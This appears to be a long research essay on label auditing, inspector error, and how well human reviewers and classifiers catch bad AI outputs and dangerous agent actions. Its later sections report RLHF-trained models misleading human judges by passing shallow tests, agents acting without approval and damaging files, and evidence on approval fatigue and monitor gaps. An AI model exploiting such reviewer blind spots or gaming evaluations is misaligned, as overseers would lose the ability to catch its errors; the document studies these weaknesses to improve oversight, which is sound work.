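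Buying more cheap labels helps less when they share their errors. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on yes-or-no classification tasks, using cheap labels from a much smaller model and correct labels that they assumed cost ten times as much. If the cheap labels were 70% accurate and their errors random, they would always be the better purchase, because ten of them would be worth 1.6 correct labels for the price of one. In the experiments, cheap labels were the better purchase only for small budgets. With enough money for about 65 correct labels, it was best to buy only cheap ones, which gave 70% accuracy. With four times as much, it was best to spend about half the money on each kind, which gave 77%. With enough for about 4,100 correct labels, it was best to buy only correct ones, which gave 87%. The cheap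 labels all came from one model, so buying more of them repeated its mistakes.

Expert checks look expensive in the table because the table counts only the labels they correct. Their main use is to find causes of error that affect many labels. At the same prices, having an expert check 500 labels costs $4,000. If the check uncovers a misread rule, and fixing it cuts random errors from 20% to 10% in the next 100,000 labels, the improvement is worth about 78,000 extra labelled pairs, or $156,000. Even a one-in-ten chance of finding such a problem would justify the audit. Experts are also better value when annotators share a mistake about facts or rules.

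The expert has to judge the answers independently rather than rely on the annotator's written reason. In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation screen showed them the answer they had rejected and said they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant picked the answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment mainly shows that people can write a convincing reason for an answer they rejected a moment earlier. Wu takes this as a sign that the preferences themselves are unstable, but the participants had made their choices before the swap.

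## Why trained inspectors miss defects

An expert audit can only correct the errors that the expert notices. Since the early 20th century, researchers have measured how often people notice problems, mostly in things checked by eye, such as machined parts, X-rayed bags and medical scans. According to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, and in manufacturing, misses are much more common than false alarms. Error rates as low as one in a thousand occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks.

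### Inspecting parts for nuclear weapons

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, tested professional inspectors on small foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes the plan. The inspectors came from five sites, had at least a year's experience, and trained for the test until they were 90% accurate. Each judged 100 tabs, taking about a minute per tab, and rated their confidence in each verdict. They then judged 40 tabs on which an earlier inspector had reported low or medium confidence.

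*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports that 82 inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones. The paper compares the 85% with an industry average of 80% and notes that it came with an unusually high scrap rate.

Signal detection theory gives a way to separate skill from strictness. It assumes that each item gives the inspector an impression of how bad it is, that these impressions follow a bell curve for good items and another for bad ones, and that the inspector rejects anything above some threshold. The distance between the two curves measures skill:

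d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The Sandia rates give a d′ of about 1.4. If the inspectors had had the same skill but rejected only 5% of good parts, they would have caught about 41% of the bad ones, so their actual catch rate depended heavily on how readily they rejected parts.

See's research also tested whether confidence ratings could show which parts needed another look. Early results suggested that this might help, but the final analysis found it neither effective nor efficient. It can fail if inspectors feel sure about many of their misses. Suppose an inspector judges 100 defective parts and misses 15. The inspector has doubts about 6 of the misses and about 20 of the 85 parts correctly rejected. A colleague with the same catch rate makes the final decision on those 26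 parts, and nobody rechecks the other 9 misses. The colleague will catch about 5 of the 6 doubtful misses but wrongly pass about 3 of the 20 rejected parts, so the second look catches only about 2 more defects overall.

### When bad items are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures that somewhat resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

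There are two main explanations for why people miss targets they rarely see, and both may be true. One is that they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each picture. The other is that they want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe research in which this higher threshold is the main cause of misses, while the ability to tell targets from other objects changes much less.

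Raising the threshold makes sense if all errors are equally bad. For a prevalence π, a checker who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should flag an item only when

P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | good) > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If misses and false alarms have equal costs, the ratio on the left has to exceed 1 when half the items are bad and 99 when 1% are. Suppose a checker has a d′ of 3 and, at 50% prevalence, misses 7% of bad items and wrongly flags 7% of good ones. If prevalence drops to 1%, the checker will make the fewest errors by raising the threshold until they miss about 51% of bad items and flag almost no good ones. They will then be wrong on 0.6% of items, compared with 7% if they had kept the old threshold. The people who missed 30% had not shifted that far. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence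 is the same as at 50% with equal costs. A manager who wants rare problems caught should therefore tell checkers how much worse a miss is, and score them accordingly.

Even trained inspectors are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues published tests of 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who were worse at finding threats in simulated bags when 5% or fewer of the bags contained one than when half did. Caruso and colleagues cite similar findings for radiologists.

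Feedback can change how rarity affects inspectors. The widening of categories that Levari and colleagues found happens when people sort items one at a time without feedback. People who get feedback on every item are repeatedly told that "nothing here" was correct, and they become more reluctant to flag anything. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant only when they received feedback. Moderators and other reviewers often get little feedback on individual decisions, so they won't necessarily miss a larger share of violations as violations become rarer. Some might start flagging harmless posts instead.

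A particular kind of target can also be rare when targets in general are common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Half of the searches contained one. Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time, but found the 30 rarest items only 27% of the time (Medical Xpress, 2013). The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

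The players weren't professionals, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see. But frequency probably caused much of the gap, because the fit was close across many items. A moderator who removes spam all day could also miss an unusual kind of threat, and the overall catch rate would barely drop because most violations would be spam.

### Misses that people would take back

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argue that in many of these misses, people notice the target but press the wrong key. After pressing "absent" hundreds of times in a row, they may press it again just as they notice the target. In the experiment, 20 young adults looked for tools among toys, birds and other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

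| Share of pictures with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Nobody received feedback, so those who corrected a miss must have noticed it themselves. Even people without the correction key slowed down after missing a rare tool, which suggests that some of them knew they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct them. That conclusion is too strong, because the miss rate after correction was still more than twice as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected.

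*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that in later studies, letting people correct their answers helped only marginally when the search was difficult. Making people wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect either. Hasty key presses probably explain much of the effect in fast, easy tasks. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that they explain what radiologists miss. Their participants took under three seconds per picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An undo button is still worth having in any review tool where people approve items quickly, because it takes almost no effort to add.

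### Long sessions

Detection can also fall as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This is a separate problem from low prevalence, which causes misses even in people who aren't tired. For continuous visual inspection, See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours. US airport screeners spend at most 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) write that the origin of that limit is unclear, and propose experiments to test whether it is right.

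See and colleagues warn that automation can make vigilance worse. When a machine finds the defects, the inspector stops actively searching and only watches the machine. More time per item doesn't always help either, because inspectors who look for too long start to report defects that aren't there.

Employers may also struggle to identify people who are naturally good at this work before hiring them. Sandia researchers collected data from more than 1,000 airport screeners at 10 airports and found large differences between individuals. But no test or group of tests, including tests of reasoning and eyesight, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy in any reasonably large sample.

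### Planted threats

Many countries require airports to plant false threats. A system called Threat Image Projection adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The images test screeners much as known-answer items test annotators, and they may also help screeners find real threats by making threats seem less rare.

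Becker and colleagues tested two ways of adding extra displays to a task in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. All 50 came with feedback and contained a T, which raised the overall share with a T to 25%. For the other students, the researchers put the extra displays in a single block halfway through, and only half of those contained a T. Both methods raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that there was no T.

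When students searched for both T and O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that this was because the planted letters drew their eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore do little to help its screeners find explosives, and a moderation team that plants only familiar violations may do little to help its moderators find unfamiliar ones.

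The number of items to plant is easy to calculate. To raise prevalence from π to π* in a batch of N real items, a team needs

x = N(π* − π) / (1 − π*)

Raising the defect rate in a batch of 1,000 from 2% to 10% takes about 89 planted bad items, while raising it to 50% takes 960. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, participants who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of targets at 2% prevalence and 19% at 10%. If planting had the same effect, checkers would miss about 4 of the 20 real bad items instead of 6. That would make the 89 extra checks worthwhile, but only if the planted items resemble the real ones and the checkers can't recognise them as fakes.

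Planting has other drawbacks. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that helped people find rare targets, but they also raised false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes. If planting raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the 980 good items in the batch would produce about 20 more false alarms, far more than the two or so extra bad items caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. A team that plants items in live work also has to make sure that approving one has no effect, so that a fake payment, for example, never goes out.

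Another remedy is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which people picked the object that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But this method flags something in every picture, and the effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the chosen object really was a target. The method could still suit a team that has time to examine a fixed number of items. For example, reviewers could pick the most suspicious message in each group of ten and pass it to a specialist.

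### A second inspector

If two people check the same items independently, the share of bad items that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Two checkers who each miss 20% would together miss only 4%. The false alarms also combine, so the team has to decide what to do when the two disagree. With the Sandia rates and independent errors, the results would be:

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
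|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 85% | 35% |
| Reject if either inspector rejects | 98% | 58% |
| Reject only if both reject | 72% | 12% |

Many operations save effort by having the second inspector check only what the first has passed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are bad, and the first inspector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good items. The second inspector receives 941 items, of which 10 are bad, so the share of bad items has fallen from 5% to about 1%. If this rarity doubles the second inspector's miss rate to 40%, 4 bad items get through instead of 2. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, 1986) identifies this fall in detection as a limit on repeat inspection. Mixing some rejected items back in, unmarked, would raise the share of bad items and also provide a second opinion on those rejections.

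Inspection errors are often not independent. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* criticises the common claim that two inspections that each catch 90% of defects will together catch 99%. If 90% of defects are obvious to everybody and 10% are invisible, the catch rate after a second inspection is still 90%.

Milder differences between defects also reduce the benefit of a second inspector. In Sandia's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Suppose two types of defect are equally common, and each inspector catches 90% of one type and 10% of the other. One inspector catches 50% overall. If their errors were independent, two inspectors would catch 75%, but here they catch only 59% because both miss most of the hard defects. This happens even if they never talk to each other or share any training.

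Experiments that show people the same picture twice can measure how many misses are due to chance. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses were almost completely random when targets were clearly visible, but that people more often missed the same target again when it was hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) attributes these repeated misses to the target itself. A second look is therefore a good remedy for lapses of attention, but for faint defects, a magnifier or a tool that draws attention to likely places should help more. *Errors in visual search* reports some success with a simple aid of this kind.

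Becker and colleagues cite one study that found double checking reduces the low-prevalence effect and another that found no benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases gave no higher catch rate than double screening. So an operation that already has two independent readers for every item may gain little by switching to planted items, unless it wants to save the second reader's time.

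### Estimating what nobody found

Two checkers' results can also show how many defects both of them missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) applies it to two people proofreading a thesis. Suppose the thesis contains T errors, and the proofreaders find shares a and b of them. They find A = aT and B = bT errors, and if they work independently they have C = abT in common. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C gives:

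T = AB / C

If one proofreader finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 of those errors are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about 4 remain. The overlap also gives an estimate of each proofreader's catch rate without an answer key. The first found 24 of the second's 30 errors, or 80%, and the second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60%.

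The estimate is too low if the inspectors tend to miss the same defects. Suppose there are 200 defects, half of the easy type and half of the hard type described above. Each inspector finds about 100, and 82 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of 122. Together the inspectors have found 118, so only 4 seem to remain, when 82 actually do. A team can reduce this bias by making a separate estimate for each type of defect, but only if it knows which types are hard.

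False alarms instead inflate the estimate, because two people rarely make the same one. If each proofreader in the first example also marked 5 correct words as errors, with none in common, the formula would give 45 × 35 / 24, or about 66. Someone should therefore confirm every reported error before using the method. Checkers who specialise also inflate the estimate. If one looks mainly for wrong facts and the other for rude language, few errors will appear on both lists, even if together they have found nearly everything.

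### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors are inspectors too, so an audited error rate includes their own mistakes. Suppose 5% of a vendor's labels are wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 labels, the auditor flags 40 of the 50 wrong labels and 19 of the 950 right ones. The audited error rate is 5.9%, close to the true 5%, but about a third of the flagged labels are right.

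The result depends heavily on how good the work is:

| True error rate | Rate the audit reports | Share of reported errors that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 32% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 18% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 9% |

Audits like this make good vendors look worse than they are and bad vendors look better. If Facebook's auditors in Phoenix had made errors at these rates, a moderator would have needed a true accuracy of about 96.2% to get the required average audit score of 95%, and a perfect moderator would have averaged 98%. Auditing a larger sample, or even every item, would not correct this distortion. *100% Inspection and Measurement Error* (Wheeler, 2011) makes the same point about factories that inspect everything they ship.

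If the client knows the auditor's catch rate s and false alarm rate f, it can work backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) gives 5%. But f is hard to measure accurately enough. Suppose the client gives the auditor 200 labels it knows are right, and the auditor wrongly flags 4. The best estimate of f is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the other two numbers were exact, the vendor's true error rate could be from about 1% to 7%. The correction is therefore more useful for showing how uncertain an audit is than for producing a precise score.

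The formula also helps explain why the creators of the TACRED dataset reported an error rate of 6.7% and a later team reported 23.9%. If the two teams had judged comparable items by the same standard, and the creators had never flagged a correct label, the creators would have caught only about 28% of the errors.

Rechecking the flagged items is usually a better use of money than a complicated correction. In the example, a second auditor would need to recheck only 59 labels to find most of the 19 false alarms, and the vendor would have good reason to request this if its pay depended on the score. The 10 wrong labels that the auditor passed are much harder to find, because they are spread among 941 labels and whoever looks for them will have to work at a prevalence of about 1%.

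## How much human reviewers of AI output catch

An audit can measure an error rate while stopping very few errors. A company that checks 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies learns roughly how many are bad, but most of the bad ones still reach customers. To stop a bad output, a reviewer has to see it and then recognise it:

share of bad outputs stopped = share that reaches a reviewer × catch rate

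If reviewers catch 70% of the bad outputs they see, reviewing a random 10% of outputs stops 7% of all bad outputs. If a filter instead sends reviewers 80% of the bad outputs, they stop 56% of the total.

The table compares the workloads for 10,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, assuming that the filter sends reviewers 5% of the good outputs and that reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the good outputs they see.

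| What reviewers see | Outputs to review | Bad outputs stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 35 | about 500 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 3 or 4 | about 50 |
| What the filter sends | about 540 | 28 | about 25 |

Reviewing every output stops the most bad replies, but 93% of the flags are false alarms, so somebody has to recheck every flag or withhold 500 good replies. At a minute per output, a full review takes 167 hours, compared with 9 for the filtered queue. The random sample is still useful for measuring the error rate if somebody checks the flags.

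*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments. In its standard case, software flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and staff correct 80% of those. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if either rate was lowered to 60%, and 21 met it if either was raised to 100%. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the first number to 24 or 25 and the second to 27, because staff could then find errors that the software had missed.

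Some bad actions never reach a reviewer, so more careful reviewers would not have stopped them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents, and in 60 of them nobody could intervene in time because the AI agent acted too fast or didn't pause for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

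### Judging answers and code

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggested that training on human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's errors harder to catch. In the experiment, 35 people had three minutes each to judge a model's answers about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes each to judge programs. RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers about the passage that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with another. For programs, the share fell from 70% to 52%.

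The programming reward only required a program to pass the two simplest tests, which imitated the students' own testing habits. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the tests students wrote, too. A model rewarded for being correct misled people far less, so the main problem was probably what the reward measured. The models were small by 2026 standards, but later experiments with other models also found that people miss many errors.

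In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with a line of code meant to test each function's result. Half of the tests were wrong. The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong ones and 26% of the right ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. That gives a d′ of 0.6, less than half that of the Sandia weapons inspectors. The session took 45 to 60 minutes, so haste is unlikely to be the only cause. The tests came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make mistakes that are harder to see.

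Extra checking isn't a good sign of effective review either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. People found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but it produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread that evidence in 5 of them.

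In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the comparison doesn't show that a longer time limit would have raised the catch rate.

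A better display can make review faster without making it more effective. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check answers from a web-browsing agent, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. One display listed the agent's steps. The other added the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Their overall accuracy was 73% with the first display and 77% with the second.

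The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came from two right answers that people rejected with the old display. With the new display, people found errors about 40 seconds faster, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. An earlier study by the same team looked more promising, with catch rates from 39% for a flowchart of the agent's steps to 65% for a list of requirements. But that study tested each design on its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain the difference.

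Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

### Judging what an agent asks to do

An agent's request can look harmless on its own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks permission to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is allowed, but the file contains the raw invoices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested cases like this on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them bad.

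Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the bad requests and refused 8% of the good ones, typically in 16 seconds. A second group, who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, stopped 68% of the bad requests and refused 13% of the good ones, in 39 seconds. A third group saw the same facts organised around the consequence, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. They stopped 76% of the bad requests and refused 14% of the good ones, in 33 seconds.

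Better information made people better at telling safe from unsafe, as well as stricter. Their d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the organised evidence. Most of the gain came from having the facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, since the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

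False alarms matter much more when bad requests are rare. If 50 of 10,000 requests were bad and the rates stayed the same, reviewers using the organised display would stop about 38 of them instead of 23. They would also refuse about 1,410 good requests instead of 830, and spend 92 hours instead of 45.

| Study | Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | 49% | 26% |
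| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old display | 12 technology employees | 54% | 8% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts on teaching | 44% | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 20 volunteers | 76% | 14% |

At these rates, if one output in 200 were bad, at least 96 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of the bad outputs than they did in these experiments, where between a quarter and a half of the items were bad, because inspectors tend to miss more when targets are rare.

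Bad items were rare in the largest recent test. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

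Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with that classifier, and there are reasons to expect a higher catch rate in real work. The testers weren't using their own computers or code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands, so we can't tell whether they misjudged the dangerous ones or were inclined to approve everything. But even if the catch rate were several times higher, reviewers would still approve many dangerous commands.

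### AI critics as aids

If people miss half of the errors, a second model could point some of them out. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into a chatbot's answers. They then compared CriticGPT with other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs, even though the contractors who inserted them had tried to choose ones that it sometimes missed.

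The critic also invented more problems than people did. When contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete or edit them, their reviews were about as complete as the critic's and contained fewer invented problems. This is the best evidence here that people can improve a critic's reviews, mainly by removing invented problems.

The same study is often cited for a more dramatic comparison, but that comparison doesn't show how much the critic helped people. The team ran the critic on chatbot answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were more likely to be bad in the first place.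 To measure the critic's effect, the team would have needed to show some people the same flagged answers without the criticism.

Later work mostly tests AI critics without a human partner. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. A person who reads only the critics' comments would miss these too, so a reviewer should separately check what an output has left out. Pooling critics would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

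*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed errors and false alarms. Its AI checker found 60% of 90 errors that researchers had inserted into AI papers. In a separate set of 60 papers, it reported 316 problems, of which people confirmed 263 (83%). Those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, which kept the share of false alarms low. In papers with fewer errors, a larger share of the problems it reported would be false alarms.

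The reviewer then has to decide which criticisms to believe, and fluent text can make that harder. Kaufman and Murali added written explanations to some of their tests and found no overall improvement in people's judgements. Confidence rose from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25 with an inaccurate or incomplete one, and these flawed explanations led to worse judgements than accurate explanations did. A critic should therefore give the reviewer something to check, such as an input that makes the program fail, rather than only an argument.

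People may also contribute most where the models lack judgement about the subject. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments run by teams of AI agents. The human in charge detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialist agents introduced. Other agents caught many errors first, so these aren't catch rates in the usual sense. But the human noticed, for example, that the measurements were 0.05 mm apart although the settings allowed 0.01 mm steps, which led an agent to correct the program.

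### What a 97% approval rate shows

Outside experiments, companies can easily count approvals but seldom know which of them were mistakes. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

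A high approval rate alone doesn't show how many bad requests a reviewer catches. If 5 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. Suppose two users each refuse 30 of the 1,000, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first refuses all 5 bad requests and 25 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. The second refuses requests at random and most likely catches none of the bad ones.

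The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, without having found an error. Users can also supervise by interrupting the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a company study in which experienced users interrupted more often, though they also more often let the agent work without approving each step.

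A rising approval rate is more suspicious, but it can also have innocent explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

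Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also commented less. But people would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved. All four main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. They could test their explanation by having experts review a random sample of early and late approvals and count the defects that the original reviewers had let through.

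In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested code and occasionally made a suggestion that didn't fit what the student was doing. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single key press also accepted more of the bad ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is inevitable, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the bad suggestions. Still, if a reviewer's approval rate is unusually high compared with others doing similar work, that is a good reason to test them, though not to punish them.

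### Industrial remedies on AI output

Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well people review AI output, and have hardly tested whether planting errors makes reviewers better. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the correct task in between, so the real difference could easily be smaller. If the effect of seeing the agent fail does fade that quickly, occasional planted errors will do little to keep reviewers alert. People also fixed more defects after seeing their results (51% in the second round, compared with 28% in the first), but practice could explain some of that gain.

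*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. It also recommends recording the time from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to fix. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review these companies' alerts. Anthropic's testers came from an outside research vendor, so their catch rate may be a poor guide to how company staff perform.

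The evidence on second readers is mostly indirect. None of the experiments described here had two people independently review an agent's action and stopped it if either objected. Anthropic's study shows how much a person would have added to its classifier. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding a person is still useful if the few extra catches are serious, but the developer Simon Willison is right to emphasise the 11% that the classifier lets through, because a tired user will let most of those through too.

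The case for shorter shifts is also inferred from industry. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. Declining attention could explain the drop, but the later group may also have contained more people who clicked quickly, and the company doesn't report whether it randomised the timing. Nobody tested a break, and even if breaks kept the refusal rate at 17%, testers would still miss about five dangerous commands in six. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either idea.

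Routing by risk has the strongest numerical support, although the food-assistance study used simulated staff. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with people, shows how routing can go wrong. Some participants wrote rules for when an agent should ask permission. In the first 94 usable sessions, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than a standard human-approval setup. When the rules referred an overreaching action to the user, people approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the standard setup. The rules may have referred harder cases, so writing rules didn't necessarily make people less careful.

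A team that uses a filter to choose which outputs people review can find out where bad outputs get through by planting some before the filter. Suppose it plants 200 bad outputs in a test system, the filter sends 160 to reviewers, and the reviewers stop 80. The filter sends on 80% of the bad outputs, the reviewers catch 50% of those, and the whole process stops 40%. A perfect filter would raise that total to only 50%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 80%, so the team should first improve what reviewers see and how much time they have.

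## Checking all the work with a model

A filter that reads every output to decide which ones people should see could also score them all. Contact centres now use software this way to audit calls, and AI developers use language models to audit annotators. Checking everything removes sampling error from an audit, but the software still makes its own errors, which tend to recur on the same kinds of item.

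### From a few calls to every call

COPC's *How Quality Automation Delivers Real Business Value* (2021) makes the financial case for automation using a contact centre with 1,000 call handlers. The software costs $660,000 a year and lets the centre cut its auditors from 20 to 4, which saves $784,000. COPC also wrote that such a centre would no longer need to calibrate its auditors, because one tool would judge every call the same way. This promise was attractive because, in COPC's assessments of clients early that year, only about a quarter of auditors were well calibrated as measured by kappa, although their departments reported that nearly all were.

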